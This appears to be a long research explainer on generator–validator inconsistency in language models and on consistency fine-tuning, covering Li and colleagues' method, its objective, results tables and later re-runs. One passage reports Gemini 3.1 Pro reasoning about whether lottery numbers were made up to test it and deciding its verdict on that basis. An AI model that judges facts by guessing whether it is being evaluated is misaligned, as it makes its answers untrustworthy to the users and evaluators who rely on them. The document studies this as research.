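| GPT 5.4 nano | 0 | 49 | 29 | 39 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65 | 82 | 83 | 83 | 82.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62 | 89 | 75 | 82 | 81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36 | 78 | 56 | 67 | 68 |

The checking scores are 18 to 39 points higher than the answering scores, but for five of the six models they are within two points of what guessing between two verdicts would give (last column). Gaps this large could therefore arise even if the models had no real advantage in checking. GPT 5.4 nano has the largest gap, although its checking is less accurate than a coin toss. The NBA games from around 2013 are better evidence of a real advantage, because GPT 5.4 scored 84% at checking there, compared with the 75% it would get by guessing.

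Refusals also complicate the comparison, because the GPT models and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes declined to state a fact, especially a lottery result, but no model ever declined to check one. Some low answering scores may therefore reflect training to admit ignorance, which evidently did not carry over to checking. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the false version in 40% of the lottery cases, compared with the 25% expected if each had decided by coin toss.

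More reasoning did not help much. With reasoning effort raised from low to medium, GPT 5.4 did not state more facts correctly. It accepted 90% of correct versions, up from 82%, but rejected slightly fewer wrong ones. Some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning was about the test itself. It accepted one set of lottery numbers because statements in such prompts often come from real data, and rejected another because the numbers were probably made up to test it.

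The fourth set of facts came from the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly American music chart, where the researchers looked for a multi-verse effect outside the laboratory. They asked models whether a song had held a certain rank in a given week. The false versions named either a random song from the top ten or the song that had held the same rank one, three or five weeks earlier or later. Both GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were worse at rejecting songs from nearby weeks than random songs, especially those from one week away.

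This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented facts, because a model could wrongly name a song from the following week even if it had never updated anything. Gemini 3 Flash's wrong answers came from earlier and later weeks about equally often, which looks more like uncertainty about dates than an old fact remaining after an update. GPT 5.4's wrong answers came more often from earlier weeks, which fits the update explanation better.

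### Why other studies found the opposite

A well-known 2023 study, *The Generative AI Paradox* by West, Lu and colleagues, seemed to show that models were better at producing responses than at checking them. It compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets, including dialogue, summarization and common-sense questions. On 10 of them, at least one of the models did better than people at writing a response but worse at selecting the correct one from a list.

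Their claim is about the comparison with people, however. It holds if a model understands less than a person who writes equally well, and the model can still be better at selecting than at writing. Suppose that a model and a person both write acceptable answers 80% of the time, and that the model selects correctly 85% of the time and the person 95%. The paradox then holds, even though the model's own accuracy gap favours checking. Something like this happened in the study's tests with images, where the systems that selected pictures were less accurate than people but more accurate than the system that made them. (The selecting and the making were done by separate systems, so those tests reveal nothing about a model that contradicts itself.)

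The scoring also made writing a response easier than it was in the tests with invented facts. Crowd workers judged whether a written response was acceptable, and a conversation usually has many acceptable continuations, but the selection task counted only the designated response as correct. The generator doesn't have this advantage with a fact such as the cure for an invented disease, because there is only one right answer.

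How well a model checks answers also depends on how difficult the wrong options are. On a summarization task, GPT-4 selected the right summary 100% of the time when the alternatives were far off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. Hu and Frank suggest that such difficult alternatives could explain why West and colleagues found that models performed better at writing than at selecting. Changing the wrong options can therefore change the size of the gap, and perhaps its direction, even when the model stays the same.

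West and colleagues also had the models write texts and then answer multiple-choice questions about them. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spend years sketching designs for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one. Errors like this were frequent, even though the researchers used only texts that people had judged correct. These questions are not quite validator prompts, because they test whether a model can read the story, not whether it can tell if the story was a good response to the original request.

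West and colleagues suggest two possible causes but did not test either. The first is that training rewards models directly for reproducing text, and rewards understanding only where it helps with that. The second is that a model learns from many authors at once, which may favour text that is typical overall over text that is right in its details.

Davidson and colleagues attribute the conflict with their own results to the kind of task but do not explain why the direction changes. The amount of training matters too. An earlier study of the open model Qwen-2 found no accuracy gap on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned those facts well enough to both state and check them.

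## How does consistency fine-tuning work?

In consistency fine-tuning, the model answers questions and judges its own answers, a filter removes the cases in which the answer and the verdict conflict, and the model then trains on the rest. This procedure doesn't address any particular cause of disagreement. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, use "consistency training" for a wider family of methods that encourage similar outputs for related inputs without anyone supplying the right outputs. Here, the related inputs are the generator and validator prompts, and the outputs have to fit each other, as the answer "15" and the verdict "True" do.

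### One sum, step by step

Li and colleagues started with inputs without answers. A program generated the arithmetic problems, and the trivia questions came from TriviaQA, without the dataset's answers. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 wrote the harmful questions and the conflicting personas and tasks. For style transfer, text-davinci-003 supplied the writing styles, and Alpaca-30B, the model being fine-tuned, wrote the sentences.

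The sum 89541 − 9374 goes through the procedure like this:

1. The model answers and judges as in the consistency test. It offers 80167 as correct and 98815 as incorrect, and then outputs "True" or "False" for whichever of the two chance selects.
2. The agreement filter keeps the pair if the verdict matches the way the answer was offered, and discards it otherwise.
3. After many sums, the model trains on both outputs of every kept pair.
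4. The trained model answers and judges again, which starts the next round.

In tasks that randomise the order of two options, the filter keeps a pair if the validator picks the letter assigned to the generator's answer. Training then reinforces "A" or "B" rather than "True" or "False".

For arithmetic, Li and colleagues had the validator write out the computation before giving its verdict. In one example from their prompt, the question is "what is 6796 less than 3" and the proposed answer is 6793. The written computation gives −6793, which doesn't match, so the verdict is "False". The validator is therefore solving the problem again and comparing the results, so agreement on arithmetic mostly means that two attempts gave the same number.

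Consistency fine-tuning does not need a labelled training set, but it does use some labelled data, because the prompts for the two arithmetic tasks contain a few worked examples with correct verdicts.

### What the filter keeps

The table shows six pairs that the same sum could produce. The answer 80267 is a made-up example of a mistake a model might make when asked for a correct answer.

| Answer | Offered as | Verdict | Filter | Who is right? |
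|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80167 | correct | True | Keeps | Both |
| 98815 | incorrect | False | Keeps | Both |
| 80167 | correct | False | Discards | Generator only |
| 80267 | correct | False | Discards | Validator only |
| 80267 | correct | True | Keeps | Neither |
| 80167 | incorrect | False | Keeps | Neither |

Pairs like the one in the second row give the training data rejections as well as acceptances. The generator wrote 98815 in response to a prompt for a wrong answer, so "False" is the consistent verdict and the pair stays in the training data. Without such pairs, every verdict in the arithmetic data would be "True", and the validator could fit the data by accepting every answer.

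But in the fourth row, the validator catches a real mistake, as a user would want, and the filter discards the case because the two outputs conflict. The remaining rejections are all of answers the model made wrong on purpose. Those may be easier to reject than an accidental error like 80267, so the validator gets little direct training in catching the model's accidental errors.

Mistakes get into the training data through the cases in the last two rows. Li and colleagues regard the filter as a way to select better data, since an answer is more likely to be right when the generator and validator agree on it. Still, about one in six of the arithmetic answers from Alpaca-30B that passed the filter was wrong.

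### The objective

Let $D$ be the set of kept pairs. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to maximise the average of $L_G + L_V$ over $D$, where

$$L_G = \log p_\theta(y_G \mid x_G), \qquad L_V = \log p_\theta(y_V \mid x_V).$$

Here $x_G$ is the generator prompt and $y_G$ is the answer the model gave to it, so $L_G$ is the log-probability of giving that answer again. In $L_V$, $x_V$ is the validator prompt and $y_V$ is the verdict. Because $x_V$ already contains the answer, the sum of the two terms is the log-probability that the model would produce this answer and then this verdict. Agreement affects training only through the choice of $D$, since neither term measures agreement or truth.

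Suppose that, when the prompt requests a correct answer, the generator writes the right answer, 80167, in 60% of samples and a wrong one, 80267, in 40%. The validator accepts 80167 with a probability of 90% and 80267 with a probability of 30%. Kept pairs with the right answer then make up 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of all samples, and those with the wrong answer make up 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%. The right answer's share is therefore 82% in the kept data, up from 60% in the original samples, so fine-tuning on this data moves the generator towards what the validator accepts.

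The same data could make the validator worse. Every kept verdict on these answers is "True", including those on the wrong answer, 80267, so a model that fitted the data exactly would accept 80267 every time instead of 30% of the time. In practice, the data cover many different sums, and the model can't memorise a verdict for each number. Whether the validator gets better or worse depends on what it generalises from the data.

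The filter also explains why this training changes a model more than plain self-training does. If a model trains on all its own outputs, sampled according to its own probabilities, the average first update is zero:

$$\sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x) = 0.$$

The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ denotes the direction in which a small change to the weights increases a quantity fastest. The sum is zero because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are. Intuitively, if a model outputs "True" half the time, half the verdicts in the data it produces are "True", and fitting those data does not change the model.

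The filter keeps only the terms from pairs in which the generator and validator agree, so their gradients no longer cancel. The first update has the same average direction as in reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for agreement and 0 for disagreement. Later updates differ because the model keeps training on the same stored outputs instead of sampling new ones.

### Rounds that restart from the base model

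In the first round, the base model (Alpaca-30B before any consistency fine-tuning) produces the data and trains on the kept pairs. The resulting model produces the data for the second round, but training in that round starts from the base model again. Li and colleagues ran three rounds this way.

Each round therefore starts from the base model's weights, and only the data carries over from the previous round. This probably limits how far the final model drifts, since it is always one fine-tuning run away from the base model. Mistakes can still carry over through the data. If the first round makes the model more likely to write 80267 and accept it, that pair appears more often in the second round's data.

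The filter also removes a smaller share of pairs in each round. At the consistency scores that Li and colleagues measured on arithmetic, it would keep about 63% of pairs in the first round, 83% in the second and 95% in the third. If a model always agreed with itself, the filter would remove nothing, even if many of the answers were wrong, and another round would be plain self-training.

### Settings

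Li and colleagues trained Alpaca-30B with low-rank adapters, which leave the original weights fixed and add a correction to selected weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two much thinner matrices, whose width, called the rank, was 32. For a 6,000 by 6,000 weight matrix, the two thin matrices together contain 384,000 numbers, compared with 36 million in the full matrix.

The learning rate, which scales the size of each update, peaked at 2 × 10⁻⁴, and each update used 64 examples. Training took three passes through the data for arithmetic, where data were abundant, and six for each of the other tasks. On eight A100 graphics processors, collecting the data took between two hours, for arithmetic and trivia, and eight hours, for plan arithmetic. Each training pass took about two hours, so a round took roughly 8 hours for arithmetic and 20 for plan arithmetic.

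The paper does not report the number of training examples or the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. At a low temperature, the model's most probable outputs are overrepresented in the data, so even unfiltered training would make the model more confident in them, and the cancellation above would no longer hold.

### A version for fixed answers

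Later researchers have mostly tested a modified method. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez and colleagues used it for comparison with their own, but their candidate answers came from datasets, not from the generator. There was no request for a right or wrong answer to compare with the verdict, so they needed another definition of agreement. They computed the log-odds scores of generator and validator for every candidate, $l_G$ and $l_V$, and took the averages $t_G$ and $t_V$ as thresholds. Their filter keeps a candidate if

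$$\mathbb{1}[l_G > t_G] = \mathbb{1}[l_V > t_V],$$

that is, if both scores are above average or neither is.

Agreement here is relative to the other candidates. If the validator gives nearly every answer a high probability of "yes", an answer with a 70% probability can fall below the average, and the filter will treat that as a low score.

The filter kept between 710 and 4,522 training examples, depending on the task and model. On TriviaQA, training on all the answers used 6,000 examples, and the filter kept 2,734 of them (46%) for Gemma-2-2B. This is close to the share it would keep if the two scores were unrelated, since they would fall on the same side of their averages roughly half the time. All the TriviaQA answers were already correct, so this run was close to ordinary supervised training on an arbitrary half of the data. Training made two passes through the data, at a learning rate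 ten times lower than in the original experiments.

Rodriguez and colleagues used the same filter as a baseline in their 2026 paper on validator-to-generator alignment, applying it to emails and other texts from GPT-4o mini and to Python functions from several models. A weak score for "consistency fine-tuning" in either paper is therefore evidence about the threshold version. It is weaker evidence about the original method, in which the model trains on answers it wrote itself.

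### Relatives of the method

Consistency fine-tuning most closely resembles self-training, in which a model labels unlabelled examples and then trains on its own labels. Li and colleagues used a version of self-training as their baseline. It trained on the same generator and validator outputs but didn't filter them for agreement, and consistency stayed roughly the same.

They also compare their method to co-training, which Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell introduced in 1998. In co-training, two classifiers use different descriptions of the same thing, such as the text of a web page and the text of the links to it, and each labels examples to train the other. The generator and validator likewise supply training data for each other. But the two classifiers in co-training do the same task, whereas the generator writes answers and the validator judges them.

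Other differences from co-training make the comparison looser than it may sound. The generator and validator share all their weights, and the validator reads the generator's answer before judging it, so they don't have separate views of the question. In co-training, one classifier can also provide training labels for cases where the other is unsure or wrong, whereas the agreement filter discards any case where the generator and validator conflict, even if one of them is right with high confidence.

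Li and colleagues consider Constitutional AI the most similar earlier method. In it, Anthropic had a model criticise its own replies according to written principles and used the criticism to make the replies less harmful. Anthropic assumed the critic was correct and left it unchanged, whereas consistency fine-tuning trains both the generator and the validator.

### Filtering as a step towards a consistent model

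Pres and colleagues give a more general description that covers any rule a set of outputs can satisfy or violate. They write the rule as a function $\phi$ that is 0 for consistent outputs and −1 for inconsistent ones. The model generates outputs, and a filter keeps those with $\phi = 0$. The remaining outputs are effectively samples from a different distribution $q$ that is always consistent. Fine-tuning on them moves the model towards $q$.

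For generator–validator pairs, it is easy to write $q$ down. If $p(y_G, y_V)$ is the probability that the model produces a certain answer and verdict, $c$ is 1 when they agree and 0 otherwise, and $Z$ is the overall agreement rate, then

$$q(y_G, y_V) = \frac{p(y_G, y_V)\, c}{Z}.$$

The filter sets the probability of every disagreeing pair to zero and scales up the rest by the same factor. The resulting distribution $q$ is closer to the original model $p$ than any other distribution that contains only agreeing pairs, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. This divergence equals $-\log Z$, which is small when the model already agrees with itself most of the time. However, $q$ can still favor wrong answers. If the model usually writes and accepts the wrong answer 80267, $q$ also puts most of its probability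 on that answer.

One round of this procedure amounts to one step of hard expectation-maximisation. The expectation step finds outputs that satisfy the rule, and the maximisation step changes the weights to make those outputs more probable. "Hard" means that the procedure uses particular outputs instead of averaging over all possible ones. Pres and colleagues use the name only for the repeated procedure and call a single round self-training. They cite Li and colleagues as an example of a single round, although Li and colleagues ran more than one.

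Pres and colleagues also recommend combining any consistency objective with ordinary training on correct answers or external rewards, because a model can satisfy a consistency rule trivially. Li and colleagues' objective includes neither, so it does not penalise errors that the generator and validator share.

### Labelling the pairs instead of discarding them

Filtering may discard a third or more of the arithmetic pairs in the first round, so Li and colleagues also tried a variant that keeps every pair. It puts the consistency label $c$ before each example, and the model trains on the sequences $[c, x_G, y_G]$ and $[c, x_V, y_V]$. If the validator rejects 80167 after the generator offered it as correct, the pair stays in the data with the label for "inconsistent". At inference, every prompt begins with the label for "consistent", which is meant to elicit the behaviour that followed that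 label in training.

This variant made the model more consistent than unfiltered self-training did, but much less consistent than filtering did. Li and colleagues speculate that the model uses some of its capacity to learn to imitate inconsistent outputs, which it will never need to do, but they did not test this. The label may also be easy to ignore, since it is a small addition to a long prompt. Ignoring it completely would be equivalent to training on the unfiltered data, so partial use of the label would produce an in-between result.

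## What did consistency fine-tuning achieve?

In experiments by Li and colleagues, three rounds of consistency fine-tuning raised Alpaca-30B's average GV-consistency from 65.1% to 94.1%, where chance is 50%. Accuracy also improved on most tasks, but usually by less, and on some tasks it later fell while consistency kept rising.

### Consistency over three rounds

The scores below are percentages. Self-training used the same outputs without the agreement filter. The label variant kept every pair and labeled each one consistent or inconsistent.

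| Task | Before training | Self-training | Label variant | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 62.9 | 62.6 | 71.5 | 82.6 | 94.5 | 96.5 |
| Plan arithmetic | 71.2 | 71.9 | 72.3 | 82.4 | 96.9 | 97.0 |
| Harmful questions | 51.6 | 53.5 | 54.3 | 79.7 | 82.0 | 82.8 |
| Prompt prioritization | 49.0 | 44.0 | 53.0 | 87.0 | 95.0 | 98.0 |
| Trivia questions | 79.9 | 74.8 | 81.0 | 92.8 | 96.8 | 96.4 |
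| Style transfer | 75.9 | 73.6 | 82.4 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 93.9 |
| **Average** | **65.1** | **63.4** | **69.1** | **85.9** | **93.0** | **94.1** |

Most of the gain came in the first round, which added 20.8 points. The next two rounds added 7.1 and 1.1. The paper's text gives 16% for the first round, which doesn't match its table. Self-training lowered the average slightly, so the gain came from the filter and not from further training on the model's own outputs. The label variant helped a little, but it reached only 53% on prompt prioritization, compared with 87% after one round of filtering.

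Training raised consistency by 29 points, less than the improvement reported in the abstract (60% to 93%) or the introduction (60% to 94%). Both reported figures start from the 59.9% that Alpaca-30B scored in the original comparison with OpenAI's models, but the training experiments started 5.2 points higher. Of that difference, 5.0 points came from adding worked reasoning steps (chain-of-thought prompting) to the prompts for the two arithmetic tasks. The rest came from a small unexplained difference on style transfer.

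The number of training passes differed between tasks, which suggests that the researchers trained a separate model for each. If so, 94.1% is an average over six specialised models rather than one model's average across all six tasks.

The gain in consistency also depended on the format of the validator prompt. In the main trivia experiment, the validator chose between two answers, and consistency rose from 79.9% to 96.4%. Li and colleagues also tried a version in which the validator judged a single answer as true or false, and consistency rose only from 51.3% to 54.5%. They describe the trends in the two versions as similar, and validator accuracy improved by about four points in both, but consistency in the true-or-false version stayed close to chance.

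A low starting point can't be the whole reason, because prompt prioritization and harmful questions also started near chance and improved by 49 and 31 points. The true-or-false format can't be the whole reason either, because the arithmetic task uses it too. The paper doesn't explain this, so it is unclear whether training would have removed contradictions like ChatGPT's on factual questions.

### New questions, styles and harms

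Li and colleagues also tested whether the consistency carried over to material outside the training data:

| Training data | Test data | Before training | Self-training | Consistency fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia from TriviaQA | Natural Questions | 71.4% | 68.3% | 86.1% |
| 40 writing styles | 12 other styles | 65.9% | 70.3% | 87.1% |
| Harmful questions on 5 topics | Harmful questions on 5 other topics | 75.3% | 75.7% | 89.9% |

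The average gain was 16.8 points (the paper gives 15%), so the model had not just memorised verdicts on its training items. But the new material was fairly similar to the training material. The training styles included "witty", "punning" and "playful", and the test styles included "humorous" and "lighthearted". The researchers count each new style as a new task, which is generous because the model still rewrites a sentence and then picks the version that fits the style better. The paper also names "exaggerated" as an unseen style, although its appendix lists it among the training styles.

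For harmful questions, the training topics were race, society, stereotypes, legal matters and toxicity, and the test topics were the economy, the environment, ethics, and physical and psychological harm. Before training, Alpaca-30B's consistency was already 75.3% on the test topics, compared with 51.6% in the main experiment. The test questions were evidently easier to answer consistently, so the 89.9% after training doesn't mean that the model did better on new topics than on familiar ones.

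None of these tests shows whether training on one kind of task, such as arithmetic, makes a model more consistent on another, such as trivia.

### Accuracy, task by task

Li and colleagues also measured the generator's and validator's accuracy separately. They calculated the right answers for the two arithmetic tasks and compared trivia answers with those in the dataset. GPT-4 graded the generator's texts in the other three tasks.

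The validator's test items came from elsewhere. For arithmetic and trivia, the researchers combined right answers with wrong ones from text-davinci-003. For harmful questions and prompt prioritization, text-davinci-003 wrote the texts and three crowd workers labelled each one. For style transfer, the validator compared positive and negative versions of Yelp reviews. The scores are again percentages:

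| Task | Side | Before training | Self-training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Generator | 66.8 | 69.1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 72.7 |
| | Validator | 74.3 | 74.5 | 86.9 | 85.4 | 82.9 |
| Plan arithmetic | Generator | 44.1 | 43.4 | 63.1 | 62.5 | 47.5 |
| | Validator | 97.0 | 97.1 | 96.5 | 95.2 | 96.3 |
| Harmful questions | Generator | 75.4 | 75.2 | 86.6 | 87.3 | 83.7 |
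| | Validator | 85.7 | 91.4 | 96.2 | 96.4 | 96.7 |
| Prompt prioritization | Generator | 41.8 | 40.4 | 77.7 | 85.5 | 83.7 |
| | Validator | 81.7 | 82.1 | 91.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Trivia questions | Generator | 66.3 | 68.4 | 67.1 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
| | Validator | 65.4 | 66.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 69.6 |
| Style transfer | Generator | 89.2 | 88.4 | 92.2 | 90.6 | 88.4 |
| | Validator | 75.4 | 75.2 | 82.7 | 85.1 | 85.3 |

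The paper is inconsistent about the average gains. The abstract gives 16% for the generator and 6.3% for the validator, while the main text gives 14% and 8.5% in the final version and 14% and 6.5% in the first version, from October 2023. Both versions have the same results table. It shows that the generator gained 12.4 points over its starting accuracy after the first round, 13.6 after the second and 10.0 after the third, which produced the final model. The validator gained 7.3, 8.3 and 8.5 points after the same rounds.

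Most of the generator's average gain came from one task, prompt prioritization. By the third round, the generator had gained 41.9 points on that task but an average of only 3.6 on the other five. Half the prompt-prioritization items ask for a text that contradicts the persona, and the right response is to decline and name the persona as the reason. Li and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5 often did this, which made the persona easy for its validator to identify. The agreement filter would favour such replies from Alpaca-30B too, so much of the gain may come from learning one kind of refusal. That would improve the generator on this task but would be weak evidence that it answers better in general.

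On trivia, the generator never beat self-training, although consistency rose by 16.5 points. The researchers suggest that when one side is much stronger, the pairs that pass the filter mostly reflect that side, so training improves only the weaker one, which on trivia was the validator. They say the same about style transfer, but its generator beat self-training in the first two rounds and matched it in the third.

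Some of the gains came from self-training itself rather than the consistency filter. On harmful questions, self-training without the filter raised validator accuracy from 85.7% to 91.4%, about half the gain from three rounds with the filter.

### When consistency rose and accuracy fell

In later rounds, accuracy sometimes fell as consistency rose. On plan arithmetic, the generator's accuracy fell from 63.1% to 47.5% between the first and third rounds, almost to its starting level, while consistency rose from 82.4% to 97.0%. On arithmetic, the validator's accuracy fell by four points over the same rounds while consistency rose by 14 points. Li and colleagues write that later rounds kept accuracy at a similar level, which is roughly true of the validator's average.

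These figures imply that the model was accepting many of its own mistakes. Let $C$ be the consistency score and $a$ the generator's accuracy when the prompt requests a right answer. Half the items request a right answer. Even if all the inconsistent items belong to that half, the validator must accept at least $1 - 2(1 - C) = 2C - 1$ of the answers in it. At most $a$ of the answers are both right and accepted, so the share of wrong answers that the validator accepts is at least

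$$\frac{2C - 1 - a}{1 - a}.$$

After the third round, this minimum is (0.94 − 0.475)/0.525, or about 89%, for plan arithmetic and about 74% for arithmetic. After the first round, it is only about 5% for plan arithmetic, and the formula gives no positive minimum for arithmetic. The calculation assumes that the consistency and accuracy tests used problems of similar difficulty.

The validator accepted 89% of the generator's mistakes on plan arithmetic, even though it scored 96.3% on its accuracy test. That test took its wrong answers from text-davinci-003, not from the model itself. The validator prompt also left out the rule that the generator must change exactly one number, so the validator only had to judge whether the resulting sum was correct. For example, one puzzle starts from 4×19 + 3×11 = 109 and has a target of 52. The answer 4×1 + 3×16 = 52 breaks the rule by changing two numbers,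 but a validator that checked the sum correctly would accept it. If the generator started giving more answers like this, the filter would have kept them. This is only a possible explanation, because the paper doesn't break down the errors.

The arithmetic task has no such loophole because its validator prompt contains the whole question. The drop in validator accuracy there fits the simpler explanation that the validator became too willing to accept wrong answers.

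The researchers plot consistency against the mean of generator and validator accuracy, and report that every round beats both the original model and self-training on both measures. On plan arithmetic, however, averaging obscures the generator's low accuracy because the validator's is high. The researchers acknowledge a trade-off between consistency and correctness on many tasks, and suggest that users choose a round according to how much they value each. That choice requires labelled answers, which the method is supposed to do without. Consistency on plan arithmetic improved in every round, so a developer who tracked only consistency would have picked the third.

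### Smaller models

With smaller versions of Alpaca, training still increased agreement, but accuracy suffered more often. Each entry shows the percentage before and after training:

| Model and task | Consistency | Generator accuracy | Validator accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, arithmetic | 50.4 → 86.4 | 39.3 → 36.9 | 53.9 → 62.3 |
| 7B, plan arithmetic | 52.9 → 77.9 | 14.6 → 19.6 | 76.3 → 72.7 |
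| 7B, harmful questions | 58.1 → 71.2 | 73.3 → 79.6 | 82.4 → 85.1 |
| 7B, prompt prioritization | 58.3 → 64.8 | 46 → 50 | 84.4 → 90.8 |
| 7B, trivia questions | 68.5 → 75.6 | 62.6 → 50.4 | 59.8 → 75.3 |
| 7B, style transfer | 60.7 → 82.2 | 61.2 → 59.8 | 63.1 → 75.4 |
| 13B, prompt prioritization | 45.7 → 70.1 | 69 → 71 | 54.3 → 63.2 |

Alpaca-7B's generator got worse on three of the six tasks, including a 12-point drop on trivia. The validator improved on five of the six, although its 85.1% on harmful questions was below the 89.9% from plain self-training. Li and colleagues point out that the mean of the two accuracies rose in every case they added for these smaller models, including trivia. But people mostly use a model to answer questions, so they would notice the generator's loss on trivia more than the validator's gain.

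In the first version of the paper, the researchers suggested that Alpaca-7B was too inaccurate to begin with, so even the pairs that passed the filter were poor training data. The final version leaves out this hypothesis but adds figures that support it. On arithmetic, the filter raised the share of correct answers in the 7B model's data only from 39.3% to 42.7%. The researchers conclude more cautiously that accuracy gains seem to grow with model size.

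### Re-runs with a different filter

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of these experiments. Rodriguez and colleagues came closest in two papers, where they used the threshold version, with its supplied answers, as a baseline for their own methods.

In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez and colleagues mainly looked at the correlation between the two scores. On category questions, such as whether a poodle is a mammal, Gemma-2-2B's correlation fell from 0.764 to 0.730 after consistency fine-tuning, while ordinary supervised fine-tuning raised it to 0.867. The model also accepted only 81.2% of its own answers, down from 92.7%, so here the method failed even by the simple yes-or-no measure. Llama-3.2-3B accepted 50% of its answers, up from 5%, but its correlation hardly changed.

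For the category questions, the researchers counted a candidate answer as endorsed if it was among the generator's 100 most probable next tokens. This rule classified 83.7% of the candidates correctly before training and 49.7% afterwards, which is no better than chance because half the candidates were right. Both right and wrong answers had moved up the generator's ranking. The dataset contains only 44 different category words, and the generator seems to have learned to favour all of them without learning which word fits which object. Supervised fine-tuning had nearly the same effect, so the agreement filter probably did not cause it.

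On the synonym task, the correlation fell for all three models tested. The largest drop was from 0.50 to 0.38, for the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-3B. On TriviaQA, the correlation rose from 0.13 to 0.38 for Llama-3.2-3B and from 0.19 to 0.40 for the instruction-tuned version. But the filter added little to these gains, because TriviaQA supplied only correct answers, and supervised training on all of them gave 0.34 and 0.35, respectively.

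Rodriguez and colleagues also trained on one task and measured another, which the original paper did not do. After consistency fine-tuning on synonyms, the correlation on category questions was almost unchanged for both Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B.

In their 2026 paper on validator-to-generator alignment, Rodriguez and colleagues used newer models and longer answers. They measured the generator by its AUROC, the chance that its score ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, where 50% is guessing. They also adjusted the generator's scores for how common each text is. The tasks were following detailed instructions, writing Python functions and naming members of a category:

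| Task and model | Generator AUROC before | After supervised training | After consistency fine-tuning | Correlation before | After supervised training | After consistency fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, Gemma-2-9B | 78.2 | 74.4 | 58.7 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Instructions, Qwen-3.5-9B | 69.3 | 73.1 | 69.8 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Python, Gemma-4-31B | 72.9 | 84.5 | 74.9 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
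| Python, Qwen-3.5-9B | 65.7 | 94.1 | 92.6 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Categories, Gemma-2-9B | 81.2 | 88.1 | 85.3 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Categories, Qwen-3.5-9B | 73.5 | 82.6 | 80.1 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

The results range from a serious loss to a large gain. On instructions, consistency fine-tuning left Gemma-2-9B's generator little better than guessing and removed nearly all its correlation with the validator. The test had only 20 prompts, but the drop of almost 20 points is much larger than the standard error of about 3. On Python, the same method raised Qwen-3.5-9B's AUROC from 65.7% to 92.6%.

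Supervised training gave a higher generator AUROC than consistency fine-tuning in all six cases, though sometimes only slightly. Consistency fine-tuning did better on correlation in two cases. It also improved one validator substantially, raising Gemma-4-31B's validator accuracy on Python from 71.4% to 88.2%, compared with 79.6% after supervised training.

These comparisons test the original method only loosely, since the generator didn't learn from its own answers and there is no sign that the researchers ran repeated rounds. The 2026 paper describes the baseline as supervised fine-tuning on the examples that pass the filter, which suggests that it used correctness labels, while Li and colleagues had none. When labels are available, dropping the examples on which the generator and validator disagree may discard the most informative ones, which would explain why training on all the labelled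 examples worked better.

The re-runs are therefore good evidence that an agreement filter doesn't reliably improve labelled data and can do harm. They don't show that Li and colleagues' results would fail to replicate with the original filter.

### The filter on newer models

*Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026) provides better evidence about unlabelled data. (Percy Liang also co-wrote the original study.) The researchers had Qwen3 models generate solutions to unlabelled questions in mathematics, science and coding, then trained each model on those of its own solutions that it had accepted as validator. Unlike consistency fine-tuning, this method trains only the generator, and the researchers didn't measure whether the generator and validator agreed more often afterward.

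The model wrote up to eight solutions to each question and checked each one up to five times, and a solution passed only if every check was favourable. For each check in the simple version, the model judged only whether the solution was correct. In the full version, it first guessed the question from the solution and compared its guess with the real question, then checked facts and logic, and finally judged correctness.

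On two recent mathematics competitions, the simple check raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy by an average of 4.9 points, and the full check raised it by 8.4. (The abstract's figure of 16.7 points is the sum of the full check's gains on the two competitions.) Both checks used the same number of solutions and repeated judgments, so the quality of the check mattered.

The filter's contribution is clearest in the coding results. Training on unfiltered solutions lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's scores on both coding tests, whereas training on filtered solutions raised them by 4.2 and 6.7 points at the best settings. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that plain self-training did little for accuracy on most tasks. A stricter check was not always better, because requiring more favourable verdicts could leave too little training data when the model wrote only a few solutions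 per question.

Gains varied less regularly with model size than in the Alpaca experiments. In mathematics, the average gain was 3.2 points for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 8.4 for the 4-billion model and 4.6 for the 8-billion model. Lee and Liang suggest that a weak model struggles to write or recognise good solutions, while a strong one can already solve many of the easier questions and so has less to learn from them.

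## When does agreement show that an answer is right?

Agreement is evidence for an answer only if the validator accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. If it accepts both equally often, its agreement does not change the probability that an answer is right, no matter how often it agrees.

### The accuracy of the kept answers

In the plain form of the agreement filter, the model answers each question and judges its own answer, and the filter keeps the answers that the validator accepts. Let $a$ be the generator's accuracy, $h$ the share of right answers that the validator accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Right answers that pass make up $ah$ of all answers, and wrong answers that pass make up $(1-a)f$. The accuracy of the kept answers is therefore

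$$\frac{ah}{ah + (1-a)f}.$$

Suppose that the model answers 100 questions, gets 60 right, and accepts 80% of its right answers, so 48 right answers pass. The rest depends on $f$:

| Wrong answers accepted ($f$) | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | All kept | Accuracy of kept answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 48 | 12 | 60 | 80% |
| 80% | 48 | 32 | 80 | 60% |
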